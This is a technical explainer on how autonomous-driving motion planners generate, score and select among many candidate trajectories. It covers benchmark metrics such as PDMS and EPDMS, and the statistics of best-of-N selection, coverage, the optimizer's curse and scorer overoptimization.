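# Choosing the safest of many sampled trajectories in autonomous driving: how it works and how much it improves safety

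## How a driving planner generates, scores and picks a trajectory

An automated car's motion planner is the software that plans where the car should be over the next few seconds. It outputs a trajectory, which is a short list of future positions and headings. In many current systems there are eight, spaced half a second apart. Early neural planners computed a single trajectory from the sensor data, and the car followed it. Many newer ones compute a set of candidate trajectories, score each for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort, and select the one with the highest score for the car to follow. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates.

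The generator produces candidate trajectories, and the scorer ranks them. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze the generators of two existing planners and trained only a new scorer on top, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Keeping the generator frozen lets an experimenter measure how much selection alone improves safety, and find the point where better selection stops helping because none of the candidates are good.

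Planners generate several trajectories because driving rarely has one right answer. A car behind a cyclist can pass or wait, and Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriveFuture* that a network that must output a single trajectory tends to average the two intentions. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem with a hand-written planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. They could not find one target speed that suited every scene, as the planner either drove aggressively or made too little progress, so they had it propose several speeds and pick one.

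### One planning cycle

A camera-based planner first takes in images, sometimes a LiDAR scan (laser measurements of distance), the car's own speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as "left" or "straight". Other planners start with a ready-made list of road users and their positions, plus a detailed map. The generator uses this input to produce N candidate trajectories, where N ranges from eight to more than eight thousand depending on the design.

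Next, the planner needs to anticipate what other road users will do. The simplest forecast assumes that each one keeps its current speed and direction, which Dauner and colleagues found good enough for their planner. Many neural planners make no explicit forecast. Their scorer takes a candidate trajectory and features computed from the images, and outputs something like a probability of collision, so any forecasting happens inside the network.

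Some planners also simulate each candidate before scoring it. A steering and speed controller tries to follow the listed positions, and a simple model of the car's movement calculates where the car would end up, which can differ from those positions. When Li and colleagues tried to construct trajectories that barely leave the road, they found that the controller smoothed away an excursion of 7 centimetres.

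Then comes the choice. The planner throws out candidates that break a firm rule, or marks them down, and takes the highest-scoring one left. In symbols, with candidates τ₁ to τ_N and a score S, it drives

τ* = argmax S(τᵢ), over i = 1, …, N.

The car follows τ* for only a fraction of a second before the planner repeats the cycle. A planner that runs ten times a second replaces a four-second plan about forty times before the car would reach the plan's last position. It therefore has many chances to correct a mistake in the fourth second, but hardly any to correct one in the first half second.

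The planner can only choose from the trajectories it generated, so if all of them lead to a collision, the highest-scoring one does too. Dauner and colleagues therefore have the car perform an emergency stop if the highest-scoring trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Ranking candidate trajectories can take much less time than generating them. The planner in *FlowR2A* (2026) generates 60 candidates per cycle. One cycle took 91 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H20 processor, including 70 to generate the candidates and about 4 to rank them. Reducing the number of candidates to four saved only 9 milliseconds, because most of the time goes into a sequence of steps that the generator has to run regardless of how many candidates it makes.

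### Where the candidates come from

The traditional method lays out a pattern of paths around the lane and combines each path with a range of speed profiles. In *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Dolan and Lee count 22 paths with up to 14 speed profiles each, using accelerations between −4 and 3 metres per second squared, for a total of up to 308 trajectories. An earlier planner in their comparison had to evaluate more than 200,000. Such a pattern makes the running time predictable and provides a spread of options that an engineer can inspect, but the car can follow only the trajectories in the pattern. For example, PDM-Closed, the planner of Dauner and colleagues, has 15 candidates (five speeds at three sideways offsets of at most a metre) and never changes lanes.

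A trajectory vocabulary is built from recorded driving instead of a hand-drawn pattern. The vocabulary in *FlowR2A* has 8,192 representative trajectories, produced by clustering 700,000 recorded ones, and is the same in every scene. Among the planners Li and colleagues review, Hydra-MDP ranks a fixed vocabulary of this kind directly, while DriveSuprim first narrows 8,192 entries to 256 and then ranks those more carefully. A large vocabulary covers many maneuvers, but most entries are useless at any given moment, such as a sharp left turn on a bridge. Most of the scores *FlowR2A* computes for its vocabulary are near zero, and few trajectories are good. Li and colleagues also object that it is only by chance that a fixed vocabulary includes a trajectory near the boundary between safe and unsafe in a particular scene.

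Neural generators compute new candidates for each scene. A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise to human trajectories and teaching a network to remove it. To generate a candidate, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the scene, until it has a plausible trajectory. FlowR2A uses flow matching, a closely related method. Different starting noise should produce a different candidate.

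Starting from different noise often produces nearly the same trajectory. A recording contains only one human trajectory per scene, so the network can do well in training by ignoring the noise and reproducing that one. *FlowR2A* describes how the samples then converge on a single trajectory, which leaves the scorer with sixty near-copies and no useful choice between them. DiffusionDrive tries to prevent this by starting the denoising from 20 typical trajectories instead of pure noise. FlowR2A trains on thousands of scored vocabulary trajectories per scene instead of the single human one.

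Vision-language-action models use a large model trained on images and text, whose general knowledge may help in unusual scenes. In ChainFlow-VLA, one network generates candidate trajectories one position at a time, and a second stage refines each of them with guidance from a vision-language model. That guidance slows the planner. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) kept the two stages and used 64 candidates, but replaced the large model with a shared video encoder. Its planner took 73 per cent less time per pass than ChainFlow-VLA under matched conditions.

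### Three benchmarks

nuPlan is a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving and lets a planner with perfect knowledge of the map and of everyone's current position drive 15-second scenarios. The other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or follow a simple car-following rule.

NAVSIM (*NAVSIM*, 2024) gives a planner real camera and LiDAR data from one recorded moment, and the planner returns a single four-second trajectory. NAVSIM scores that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its standard test set, navtest, has about 12,000 moments, chosen so that a planner fails if it just holds its speed and heading. The human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on this set.

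*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs recorded streets as photorealistic 3D scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves, so a camera-based planner's decisions affect the images it receives next. It offers more than 400 scenarios, some with deliberately aggressive traffic. Its HD-Score combines collisions, road departures, time to collision and comfort with the share of the route completed.

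### What the checks measure

NAVSIM's checks come largely from nuPlan. The evaluator applies them to the car's simulated motion at 41 instants, a tenth of a second apart.

To check for collisions, it tests whether the car's outline overlaps anyone else's at each instant. It counts only collisions for which the car is at fault, meaning that the car hits something with its front, hits a stationary object, or touches something with its side while straddling lanes or crossing an intersection. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian scores 0, one with a traffic cone or similar object scores 0.5, and anything else scores 1. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, exempt other collisions because the replayed traffic cannot react. If the car waits a moment longer than the human driver did, the recorded vehicle behind may drive straight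 through it. But the exemption also means that a plan that makes a rear-end collision likely can still score 1.

The time-to-collision check detects near misses. At every instant, the evaluator projects the car's motion forward at its current speed and heading, in steps of 0.3 seconds, and fails the trajectory if this leads to a collision within 0.9 seconds. A car moving at 10 metres per second therefore needs nine metres of clear road between it and a stationary obstacle ahead.

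Drivable-area compliance drops to 0 if any corner of the car's outline leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas on the map, no matter how far. The check depends on the map's accuracy, and *FlowR2A* reports that gaps between neighbouring map areas cause false alarms.

Progress is the distance covered along the route divided by the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover in the same scene given the true positions of everything. This ratio is capped at 1.

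Comfort comes down to six limits, which Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, the documentation of an open-source driving system, lists in numbers:

| Quantity | What a passenger notices | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | Speeding up and braking | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | Sideways push in a bend | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | Any sudden lurch | 8.37 m/s³ |
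| Longitudinal jerk | A stab at brake or accelerator | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | How fast the car rotates | 0.95 rad/s, about 54° per second |
| Yaw acceleration | How abruptly the rotation starts | 1.93 rad/s² |

A trajectory gets a comfort score of 1 if it stays within all six limits at every instant, and 0 otherwise. Hard emergency braking breaks the first limit, which is a good reason to give comfort less weight than safety. According to *FlowR2A*, nearly every trajectory passes in the first version of NAVSIM, so comfort barely affects the ranking there.

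### Filters, weights and privileged information

The scorer has to combine these checks into one ranking. The classical method is a weighted sum, in which the scorer multiplies each cost by a weight, adds the results and picks the candidate with the lowest total. Gu and colleagues object that nobody can tune such a sum by intuition once it has many terms (one planner they cite had thirteen), and that it cannot give one check priority over another. Enough progress can outweigh passing closer to a pedestrian, unless the weights happen to prevent it.

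A hard filter removes any candidate that breaks a rule. Gu and colleagues combine filters with a ranking that compares candidates on several criteria in strict order of importance: distance to stationary objects, distance to moving objects, lateral and longitudinal acceleration, and deviation from the reference speed and path. Candidates with roughly equal values on one criterion count as tied, and the next criterion decides between them. Without those ties, the first criterion would decide every choice, and the car would always stay as far from stationary objects as it could.

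When information is uncertain, a hard filter can discard the best candidate because of one false alarm. Learned scorers therefore usually multiply probabilities instead. The multiplied safety term acts as a hard filter only when the scorer is certain whether a candidate will collide. Otherwise, a more dangerous candidate can still get the highest score. Suppose a scorer gives one candidate a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a collision and 1.00 for everything else, and gives another a 99 per cent chance and 0.88 for everything else. The products are 0.90 and 0.87, so the planner picks the first candidate, even though it is ten times as likely to crash.

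The weights within such a score still affect which trajectory the planner picks. In *FlowR2A*, tripling the weight on time to collision without retraining raised the share of scenes with no at-fault collision from 98.8 to 99.1 per cent. Progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0, and the overall score barely changed.

The information available to a scorer matters more than how it combines its checks. NAVSIM's evaluator has the exact map and the recorded future of every road user. A planner in nuPlan has the exact map and every road user's true current position, but must forecast their movements. A car on the road and a driving system tested in NAVSIM must both infer the map and current positions from sensor data, because Dauner and colleagues reserve NAVSIM's map for the evaluator. Camera-based scorers are trained to reproduce the evaluator's scores from sensor data. They typically estimate each check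 separately, then combine the estimates with the benchmark's formula.

*FlowR2A* reports two failures, one caused by missing information and the other by poor scoring. In the first, the car hits a vehicle that comes into view only partway through the plan, and re-ranking the candidates can do little about that. In the second, most of the 60 candidates are fine, but the scorer ranks an unsafe one highest. A better scorer would have fixed this failure, and *FlowR2A* identifies the scorer as the easier bottleneck to fix.

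### PDMS and EPDMS

NAVSIM's first version combines its checks into the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS. NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort:

PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

*Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that failing either of the first two factors makes the whole score zero, whereas the terms inside the bracket can be traded off against each other. The zero-score rate, which is the share of scenes in which the driven trajectory scores zero, is often a better indicator of safety than the average score.

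The formula scores each scene separately, and *S2Planner* (2026) cautions against applying it to published averages. TransFuser, an older planner, averages 97.7 on NC, 92.8 on DAC, 79.2 on EP, 92.8 on TTC and 100 on C. The formula gives 80.1 for those averages, but TransFuser's actual PDMS is 84.0. The result is too low because a scene with a collision usually also fails time to collision, and multiplying the averages penalizes that scene twice.

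The second version uses an extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC and TLC are new gates that check whether the car drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. In the Autoware Foundation version, covering 2 to 6 metres in an oncoming lane within one second halves the DDC score, and 6 metres or more reduces it to zero. LK penalises a car that stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for two seconds. HC applies the comfort limits to the car's past motion and the plan joined together, which reveals any jolt where they meet. EC compares the plan with the previous one and penalises a planner whose plans keep changing. Another rule, the human filter, waives a failure when the recorded human driver failed the same check, except for EC.

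Early evaluation code for EPDMS did not apply the human filter correctly, so Hong and colleagues report the old and new scores separately because they are not comparable. A harder test set, navhard, uses the method from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025). This method scores the planner once on the recorded view and again on synthetic views prepared in advance around places the car might have reached. It gives the most weight to the synthetic views nearest to where the plan ends, then multiplies the two scores. The paper reports an R² of 0.8 between this method and full closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method.

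### Four candidates, one choice

Take an invented scene. The car rolls at 2 metres per second towards a van parked half across its lane, 8 metres ahead. PDM-Closed could safely cover 20 metres in the next four seconds. The generator offers four candidates:

| Candidate | Distance | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accelerate in lane, hit the van | 22 m | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
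| B: swerve round the van late and sharply | 18 m | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 79.2 |
| C: pull out early and pass smoothly | 14 m | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 87.5 |
| D: roll gently to a stop | 2 m | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 62.5 |

C scores (3.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.875, or 87.5 out of 100. A makes the most progress but scores zero because of the collision gate. Without the gate it would score 58.3, almost the same as D, so a weighted average alone doesn't penalize crashes enough. D gives the gentlest ride but gets no more credit for comfort than C, because the comfort check only tests whether a trajectory stays within the limits. C and D do equally well on every safety check, and C scores higher because it makes more progress.

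The best available score is the true score of the best candidate in the set, here 87.5. Only a perfect scorer would always obtain it. Selection regret is the best available score minus the true score of the candidate that the planner actually picks:

regret = max S(τᵢ) − S(picked)

A scorer that underrates the sharpness of the swerve and picks B has a regret of 8.3, while one that misses the van and picks A has a regret of 87.5. If B and C are removed from the set, a perfect scorer picks D and has zero regret, but the car sits behind the van and scores 62.5. If only A is left, the regret is also zero, and the car crashes. A better scorer can raise the score by at most the regret, and any further improvement requires different candidates.

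Both quantities also depend on the rule that defines the true score. Suppose passing the van takes C about 4 metres along the oncoming lane within one second, and the human driver in the recording did not do the same. C's score falls to 45.3 under EPDMS, even with full marks for lane keeping and comfort. D, which is stationary behind the van, scores 71.9 and becomes the best available candidate. Picking C therefore gives a regret of 26.6 under EPDMS, compared with zero under the first formula.

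## What the mathematics of selection predicts

With a perfect scorer, the car drives an unsafe trajectory only when every candidate is unsafe. Suppose that in a given scene each candidate is safe with probability p, independently of the others. All N candidates are then unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is safe, which researchers call coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

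If each of eight candidates has an independent probability p of being safe, all eight are unsafe about once in 100 million tries when p = 0.9, 5.8 per cent of the time when p = 0.3, and always when p = 0.

Most work on this mathematics concerns language models, which can also generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The formulas are the same for trajectories, although some of their assumptions fit driving less well.

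### Averaging over scenes

Traffic mixes easy scenes with hard ones. Take an invented test set in which 90 per cent of scenes have p = 0.9, 8 per cent have p = 0.3 and 2 per cent have p = 0. With a perfect scorer, the share of all scenes in which the car still drives an unsafe trajectory is:

| N | From easy scenes (p = 0.9) | From hard scenes (p = 0.3) | From hopeless scenes (p = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
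| 1 | 9.0% | 5.6% | 2.0% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 16 | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Eight candidates remove most of the failures, but no number of candidates brings the failure rate below 2 per cent. With the test set's average p of 0.834, the coverage formula predicts that all eight candidates will fail in about six scenes out of ten million, which is too low by a factor of more than 40,000.

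*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same error with real data. A small language model solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96 per cent of them. Calculated from the measured solve rate for each problem, the figure is only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

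Failures also disappear more slowly when scenes vary in difficulty. Within one scene, the chance of having no safe candidate falls exponentially with N. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across scenes, the average of (1 − p)^N is 1/(N + 1), so eight candidates leave 11 per cent of scenes without a safe option, and halving that share takes about twice as many candidates. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the slow decline depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Early gains from adding candidates therefore come mostly from easy scenes, and it's a mistake to extrapolate from them.

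A scene can be hopeless because no trajectory avoids the collision, or because the generator never produces one that does. Suppose a car pulls out too close to brake for, and the only way past is two metres to the left. PDM-Closed has no safe candidate because it moves at most a metre sideways, but another generator might have one. Iyengar shows that mixing in a second generator raises coverage only if it does better on the tasks where the existing one still fails. It may not, because the success rates of two different language models on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80.

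### What independence means here

The coverage formula assumes that, within a scene, one candidate's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This holds for a diffusion generator that starts each candidate from its own random noise, even if the candidates turn out to be near-copies of one trajectory. But p is then close to 1 in scenes where that trajectory is safe and close to 0 where it isn't. If the generator always repeats the same trajectory within a scene, and that trajectory is safe in 83.4 per cent of scenes, it fails in the other 16.6 per cent at every N.

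A trajectory vocabulary, or a network that produces a fixed set of candidates together, doesn't draw candidates independently, and a well-designed set can do better than the formula predicts. Suppose that only braking works in half of all emergencies, only swerving works in the other half, and the generator picks one of the two at random. Two independent candidates will both be wrong a quarter of the time, whereas a set that includes one of each always contains the maneuver that works.

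### An imperfect filter

Now replace the perfect scorer with a filter that passes safe candidates at rate t and unsafe ones at rate f. Of all the candidates, a share pt are safe and pass, while a share (1 − p)f are unsafe and pass anyway. A random pick among those that pass is safe with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.2, this gives 98 per cent for p = 0.9, 83 per cent for p = 0.5 and 20 per cent for p = 0.05. The filter is equally accurate in all three scenes, but in the last one there are 19 unsafe candidates for every safe one, so most of the candidates that pass are unsafe. If the generator produces 64 candidates there, at least one is safe 96 per cent of the time, but the car still picks an unsafe one about four times in five.

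Sampling more candidates can't fix this, since it adds safe and unsafe trajectories in the same proportion as before. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about computer programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. Faulty programs sometimes pass the tests, which caps the method's accuracy regardless of the computing budget.

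When N is small, the filter may also reject everything. Iyengar accounts for this by multiplying the formula by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of candidates that pass. For the scene with p = 0.05, the outcomes are:

| N | Nothing passes | The pick is safe | The pick is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| 8 | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| 64 | under 0.001% | 20% | 80% |

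Iyengar counts an empty result as a failure, which is reasonable for a model that has to answer a question, but a car can make an emergency stop if the filter rejects every candidate. If stopping is safe in this scene, going from one candidate to 64 makes the car much more dangerous, because the filter gets more chances to pass a trajectory it should reject. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they penalized wrong answers, with the best number of attempts often below ten.

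In the invented test set, this filter raises the floor on the failure rate for large N from 2 per cent to 6.7 per cent. Hopeless scenes still account for 2.0 points, while hard scenes now add 2.6 and easy scenes 2.1. The filter rarely makes a mistake in an easy scene, but easy scenes are so common that its mistakes there cause about as many failures as the hopeless scenes do.

Iyengar also proves that false passes lower the success rate by at most N times f. With eight candidates and f = 0.1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.8 percentage points. The same guarantee for a vocabulary of 8,192 trajectories requires an f of about one in a million. The guarantee assumes the worst case, so a real planner may work with a less accurate filter, but a larger candidate set does need a more accurate one.

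A majority vote among several filters can help if their errors are independent. Three independent copies of this filter would pass 99 per cent of safe candidates and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, which raises the 20 per cent figure to 33 per cent. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote changes nothing. In Iyengar's data on mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Voting lowers accuracy when it increases false passes by a larger factor than correct ones. Driving scorers that all use the same camera images are at risk of making the same mistakes, because none of them can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

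### Noisy scores and the optimizer's curse

Planners usually pick the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one that passes. To see what that does, let each candidate's true quality Q follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q. The scorer outputs S = Q + E, where the error E is also normal, has mean zero and standard deviation σ_E, and is independent of quality. The scores then have standard deviation σ_S, with σ_S² = σ_Q² + σ_E². The scorer's reliability,

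λ = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²),

is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. A perfect scorer has λ = 1, and one that outputs pure noise has λ = 0.

If a candidate has score s, its expected quality is μ + λ(s − μ). A candidate that scores 10 points above average is therefore only 10λ points better than average, as the rest of its lead is probably luck. The highest of N scores averages μ + σ_S m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.42 for eight and 2.34 for 64. Combining the two steps gives

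expected true quality of the pick = μ + λ σ_S m_N = μ + √λ σ_Q m_N

expected overstatement = (1 − λ) σ_S m_N.

Selecting with a perfect scorer would improve on a random pick by σ_Q m_N, and selecting with an imperfect one gives √λ times that gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives both results for language models that repeatedly adopt whichever change measured best, and compares the gain to a formula breeders use to predict how much of a selected trait the next generation inherits.

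Here is an example with an average quality of 60, σ_Q = 10 and σ_E = 7.5, so that λ = 0.64 and √λ = 0.8:

| N | Score of the pick | True quality of the pick | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| 8 | 77.8 | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| 64 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 83.4 |

Going from one candidate to eight improves true quality more than going from eight to 64. Selection regret, the difference between the last two columns, grows from about 3 points at N = 8 to almost 5 at N = 64. The larger set still gives the car a better trajectory, so rising regret alone is not a reason to use fewer candidates.

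The score of the pick is too high in every row after the first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an upward error helps a candidate come first. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The overstatement shrinks as the true values move further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, it is 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart, and the chance of picking the best option is 73 per cent. At three standard deviations, the overstatement is 0.07 and the chance is 98 per cent. The original paper gave an overstatement of only 0.22 at one standard deviation because of an error in the simulation.

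Overstatement and regret are easy to confuse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines them separately. With three equally good options, the overstatement is at its largest but the regret is zero, since any choice is as good as any other. Likewise, when a generator produces sixty near-copies of a trajectory, the scorer can't choose badly among them, but the score of its pick is inflated.

This inflation matters if the planner uses the score for anything besides ranking. Suppose it makes an emergency stop whenever the chosen trajectory's estimated chance of avoiding a collision falls below some limit. The planner will then stop too rarely, because selection favours estimates that are too high. Shrinking every score towards the average by the factor λ corrects this without changing the ranking.

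The ranking itself becomes less reliable if the scorer judges some candidates more accurately than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. If one bidder knows the exact value and the others guess, the informed bidder wins only when all nine others guess too low, or about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if a planner had an exact score for a trajectory that keeps to the lane and noisy scores for nine equally good but unusual maneuvers, it would almost always choose an unusual maneuver.

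### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the Gaussian model, an extra candidate never lowers the expected quality of the pick, because it can only raise the highest score, and a higher score always means higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes this point, but its experiments show quality declining as candidates are added.

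They used a large reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, as the source of true quality. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and picked the best of up to 60,000 answers with each. True quality rose at first and later fell, following the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the decline sets in. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so the decline began later. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the scorer learns to prefer length, and a search through thousands of answers then finds some that are far too long.

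Very large errors can also undo the benefit of selection if they are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error and has little to do with quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with such errors, the expected quality of candidates that meet a required score falls back to the overall average as that score rises. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar result for quality that has an upper limit, as driving scores do. With Gaussian errors, the selected candidate approaches the best possible quality as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, its quality levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually becomes no better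 than a random candidate.

All of these results assume that errors are independent of quality. Without that assumption, even Gaussian errors can cause a decline. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can become worse than a random pick if the errors are largest on the worst candidates. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the scorer makes no errors on very good and very bad candidates but large ones on mediocre candidates. The highest scores all go to mediocre candidates, even though the errors average zero at every quality level.

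Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline begins. Let good candidates have the higher average score, by a margin D, and let the scores of bad candidates have the larger standard deviation, by a margin G. In a small set, the higher average decides which candidate wins. In a large one, the wider spread does, because it produces more extreme scores. The top bad candidate catches up with the top good one at roughly

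N = exp(D² / 2G²).

If D = 1 and G = 0.5, this happens at about seven candidates. If G is 0.25, it takes about 3,000. The formula only roughly estimates the crossover, but it explains why one planner might work well with a large vocabulary while another gets worse after a handful of candidates.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set a limit on the damage without assuming any particular shape for the errors. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's own candidates. The pick is one of N draws, so any type of trajectory is at most N times as likely to be the pick as it is to be a single draw. The mean squared error on the pick is therefore at most Nε², and the root-mean-square error is at most ε√N. If a share p of draws is good, their bound on how far the pick falls short of a good trajectory is, leaving out constant factors,

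e^(−Np) + ε√N,

with quality measured from 0 to 1. The first term is almost the same as the chance that no candidate is good, and it falls as N grows. The second term rises. With ε = 0.05, the balance between them is at around 10 candidates for p = 0.3 and around 60 for p = 0.05, so harder scenes justify a larger set.

The bound is pessimistic. For 64 candidates, its second term alone is 0.4, or 40 points out of 100. Huang and colleagues show that results with some scorers do get worse in proportion to √N, but they constructed those cases for the proof. They also propose an algorithm that picks at random among candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, favoring higher scores. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. However, a car that made a new random choice ten times a second might keep switching between passing a cyclist and waiting, so the method would need changes before a car could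 use it.

Declines seem to be uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues tested learned scorers on public sets of 32 answers per question in five subjects, and the scorers' highest-ranked answers were worse than average only for some programming tasks. In a separate experiment with mathematics answers, one scorer did best with 64 candidates when it was given both the question and the answer. When it was given only the answer, its results peaked at four candidates and were 6 percentage points lower at 256. The decline mostly disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, which suggests that the unfamiliar format contributed more to the decline than the missing information did.

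### Best available score minus regret

The definition of regret can be rearranged to give

score of the pick = best available score − selection regret.

This is true for any generator and scorer, with no assumptions about independence or the distribution of errors. Adding candidates to an existing set can't lower the best available score, so if the car does worse with a larger set, regret must have grown by more than the best available score did.

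The zero-score rate splits in the same way, into scenes where every candidate scores zero and scenes where the scorer picks a zero even though the set contains something better. With the imperfect filter above, the first kind accounts for 2.0 percentage points of the 6.7 per cent failure rate and the second for 4.7.

*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports these quantities for an existing camera-based planner with 64 candidates. The average candidate has a PDMS of 79.7, the one the scorer picks has 93.7, and the best available has 99.3. The scorer therefore gains 14.0 of a possible 19.6 points, or 71 per cent. In the Gaussian model this share equals √λ, so the scorer's reliability, λ, would be about 0.5. This is only a rough estimate, because many trajectories score exactly 0 or 100 and the true distribution is far from normal.

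### Which assumptions carry over to driving

Scenes in which the generator never produces a safe trajectory set a floor on the failure rate. This floor applies fully to driving, because a planner can only pick a trajectory it has generated. Its size depends on the generator and the test set, and has to be measured.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality does not hold for trajectory scorers. If a scorer outputs the probability of avoiding a collision, its scores must lie between 0 and 1, so any error is an underestimate for a trajectory that is certain to be safe and an overestimate for one that is certain to crash. Missing information also makes errors depend on quality. A scorer that misses a stationary van overrates trajectories that hit the van but not those that go around it. Raising every candidate's score equally would not change the choice, but this error raises only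 the scores of trajectories that crash.

Restricting scores to between 0 and 1 does not rule out the problem of heavy tails. As Gui and colleagues note, best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, and a network that squeezes an unlimited number into that range preserves the order. A candidate whose score is inflated by a freak error still ranks first, with a score of 0.999 instead of 50.

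A scorer can also be accurate on average but wrong about the few trajectories it rates highest. Those errors matter because, with 64 candidates, the pick comes from the top 1 per cent of the score distribution about half the time. The most useful test of a driving scorer is therefore how good its top-rated candidates are. Ang and colleagues checked this for their own planner and found that, among candidates with a predicted score of at least 95, about 97 per cent had a true score of at least 90. The true scores came from the benchmark's evaluator, so this result does not cover dangers that the evaluator misses.

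Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's error on candidates from the generator it will work with. Engineers can meet this condition by training the scorer on that generator's output. If they later switch generators, the measured error no longer applies, even if the new candidates are better.

Finally, the formulas describe a single choice in a fixed scene, whereas a car chooses again a fraction of a second later. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so the scorer is likely to repeat its mistakes. If its errors were independent from one cycle to the next, the car could often correct a bad choice before it mattered. The car's choices also affect which scenes it meets. Accelerating towards a junction can turn a scene with many safe candidates into one with none, which a planner that slows down early may avoid.

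## Hand-written costs in simulation with perfect perception

When a scorer has the exact map and every road user's true position, perception errors such as missing a parked van can't cause a bad choice. The cause must be its forecasts, its hand-written costs, or a lack of good candidates. Hand-written costs also make a choice easy to trace, because anyone can calculate which of two trajectories scores better and by how much.

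### Weights as exchange rates

Frenet sampling, which Moritz Werling and colleagues introduced in 2010, is a common way to produce candidates for such a scorer. It describes the car's position by its distance along a reference line, usually a lane centre, and its sideways distance from that line. The planner combines several final offsets, speeds and durations, and connects each combination to the car's current motion with a smooth curve. A typical cost for the sideways part is

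cost = k_j ∫ jerk² dt + k_t T + k_d d²,

where T is the duration of the maneuver, d is the distance from the reference line at its end, and k_j, k_t and k_d are weights that an engineer sets by hand. The three terms penalise discomfort, slowness and ending up away from the line.

Suppose the car has to move 3 metres sideways to reach the reference line. For the smoothest possible curve, the jerk integral equals 720 × 3² / T⁵, and the total cost is lowest when T⁶ = 32,400 k_j / k_t. If a 3-second maneuver has the lowest cost, raising the comfort weight k_j by a factor of 64 shifts the minimum to 6 seconds and reduces the peak sideways acceleration from 1.9 to 0.5 metres per second squared. But at 10 metres per second, the gentler maneuver moves the car only 1.5 metres sideways in the first 30 metres of road, while the quicker one moves it the full 3. The gentler maneuver would therefore hit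 a parked truck at that point if the car needed to move 2 metres sideways to clear it.

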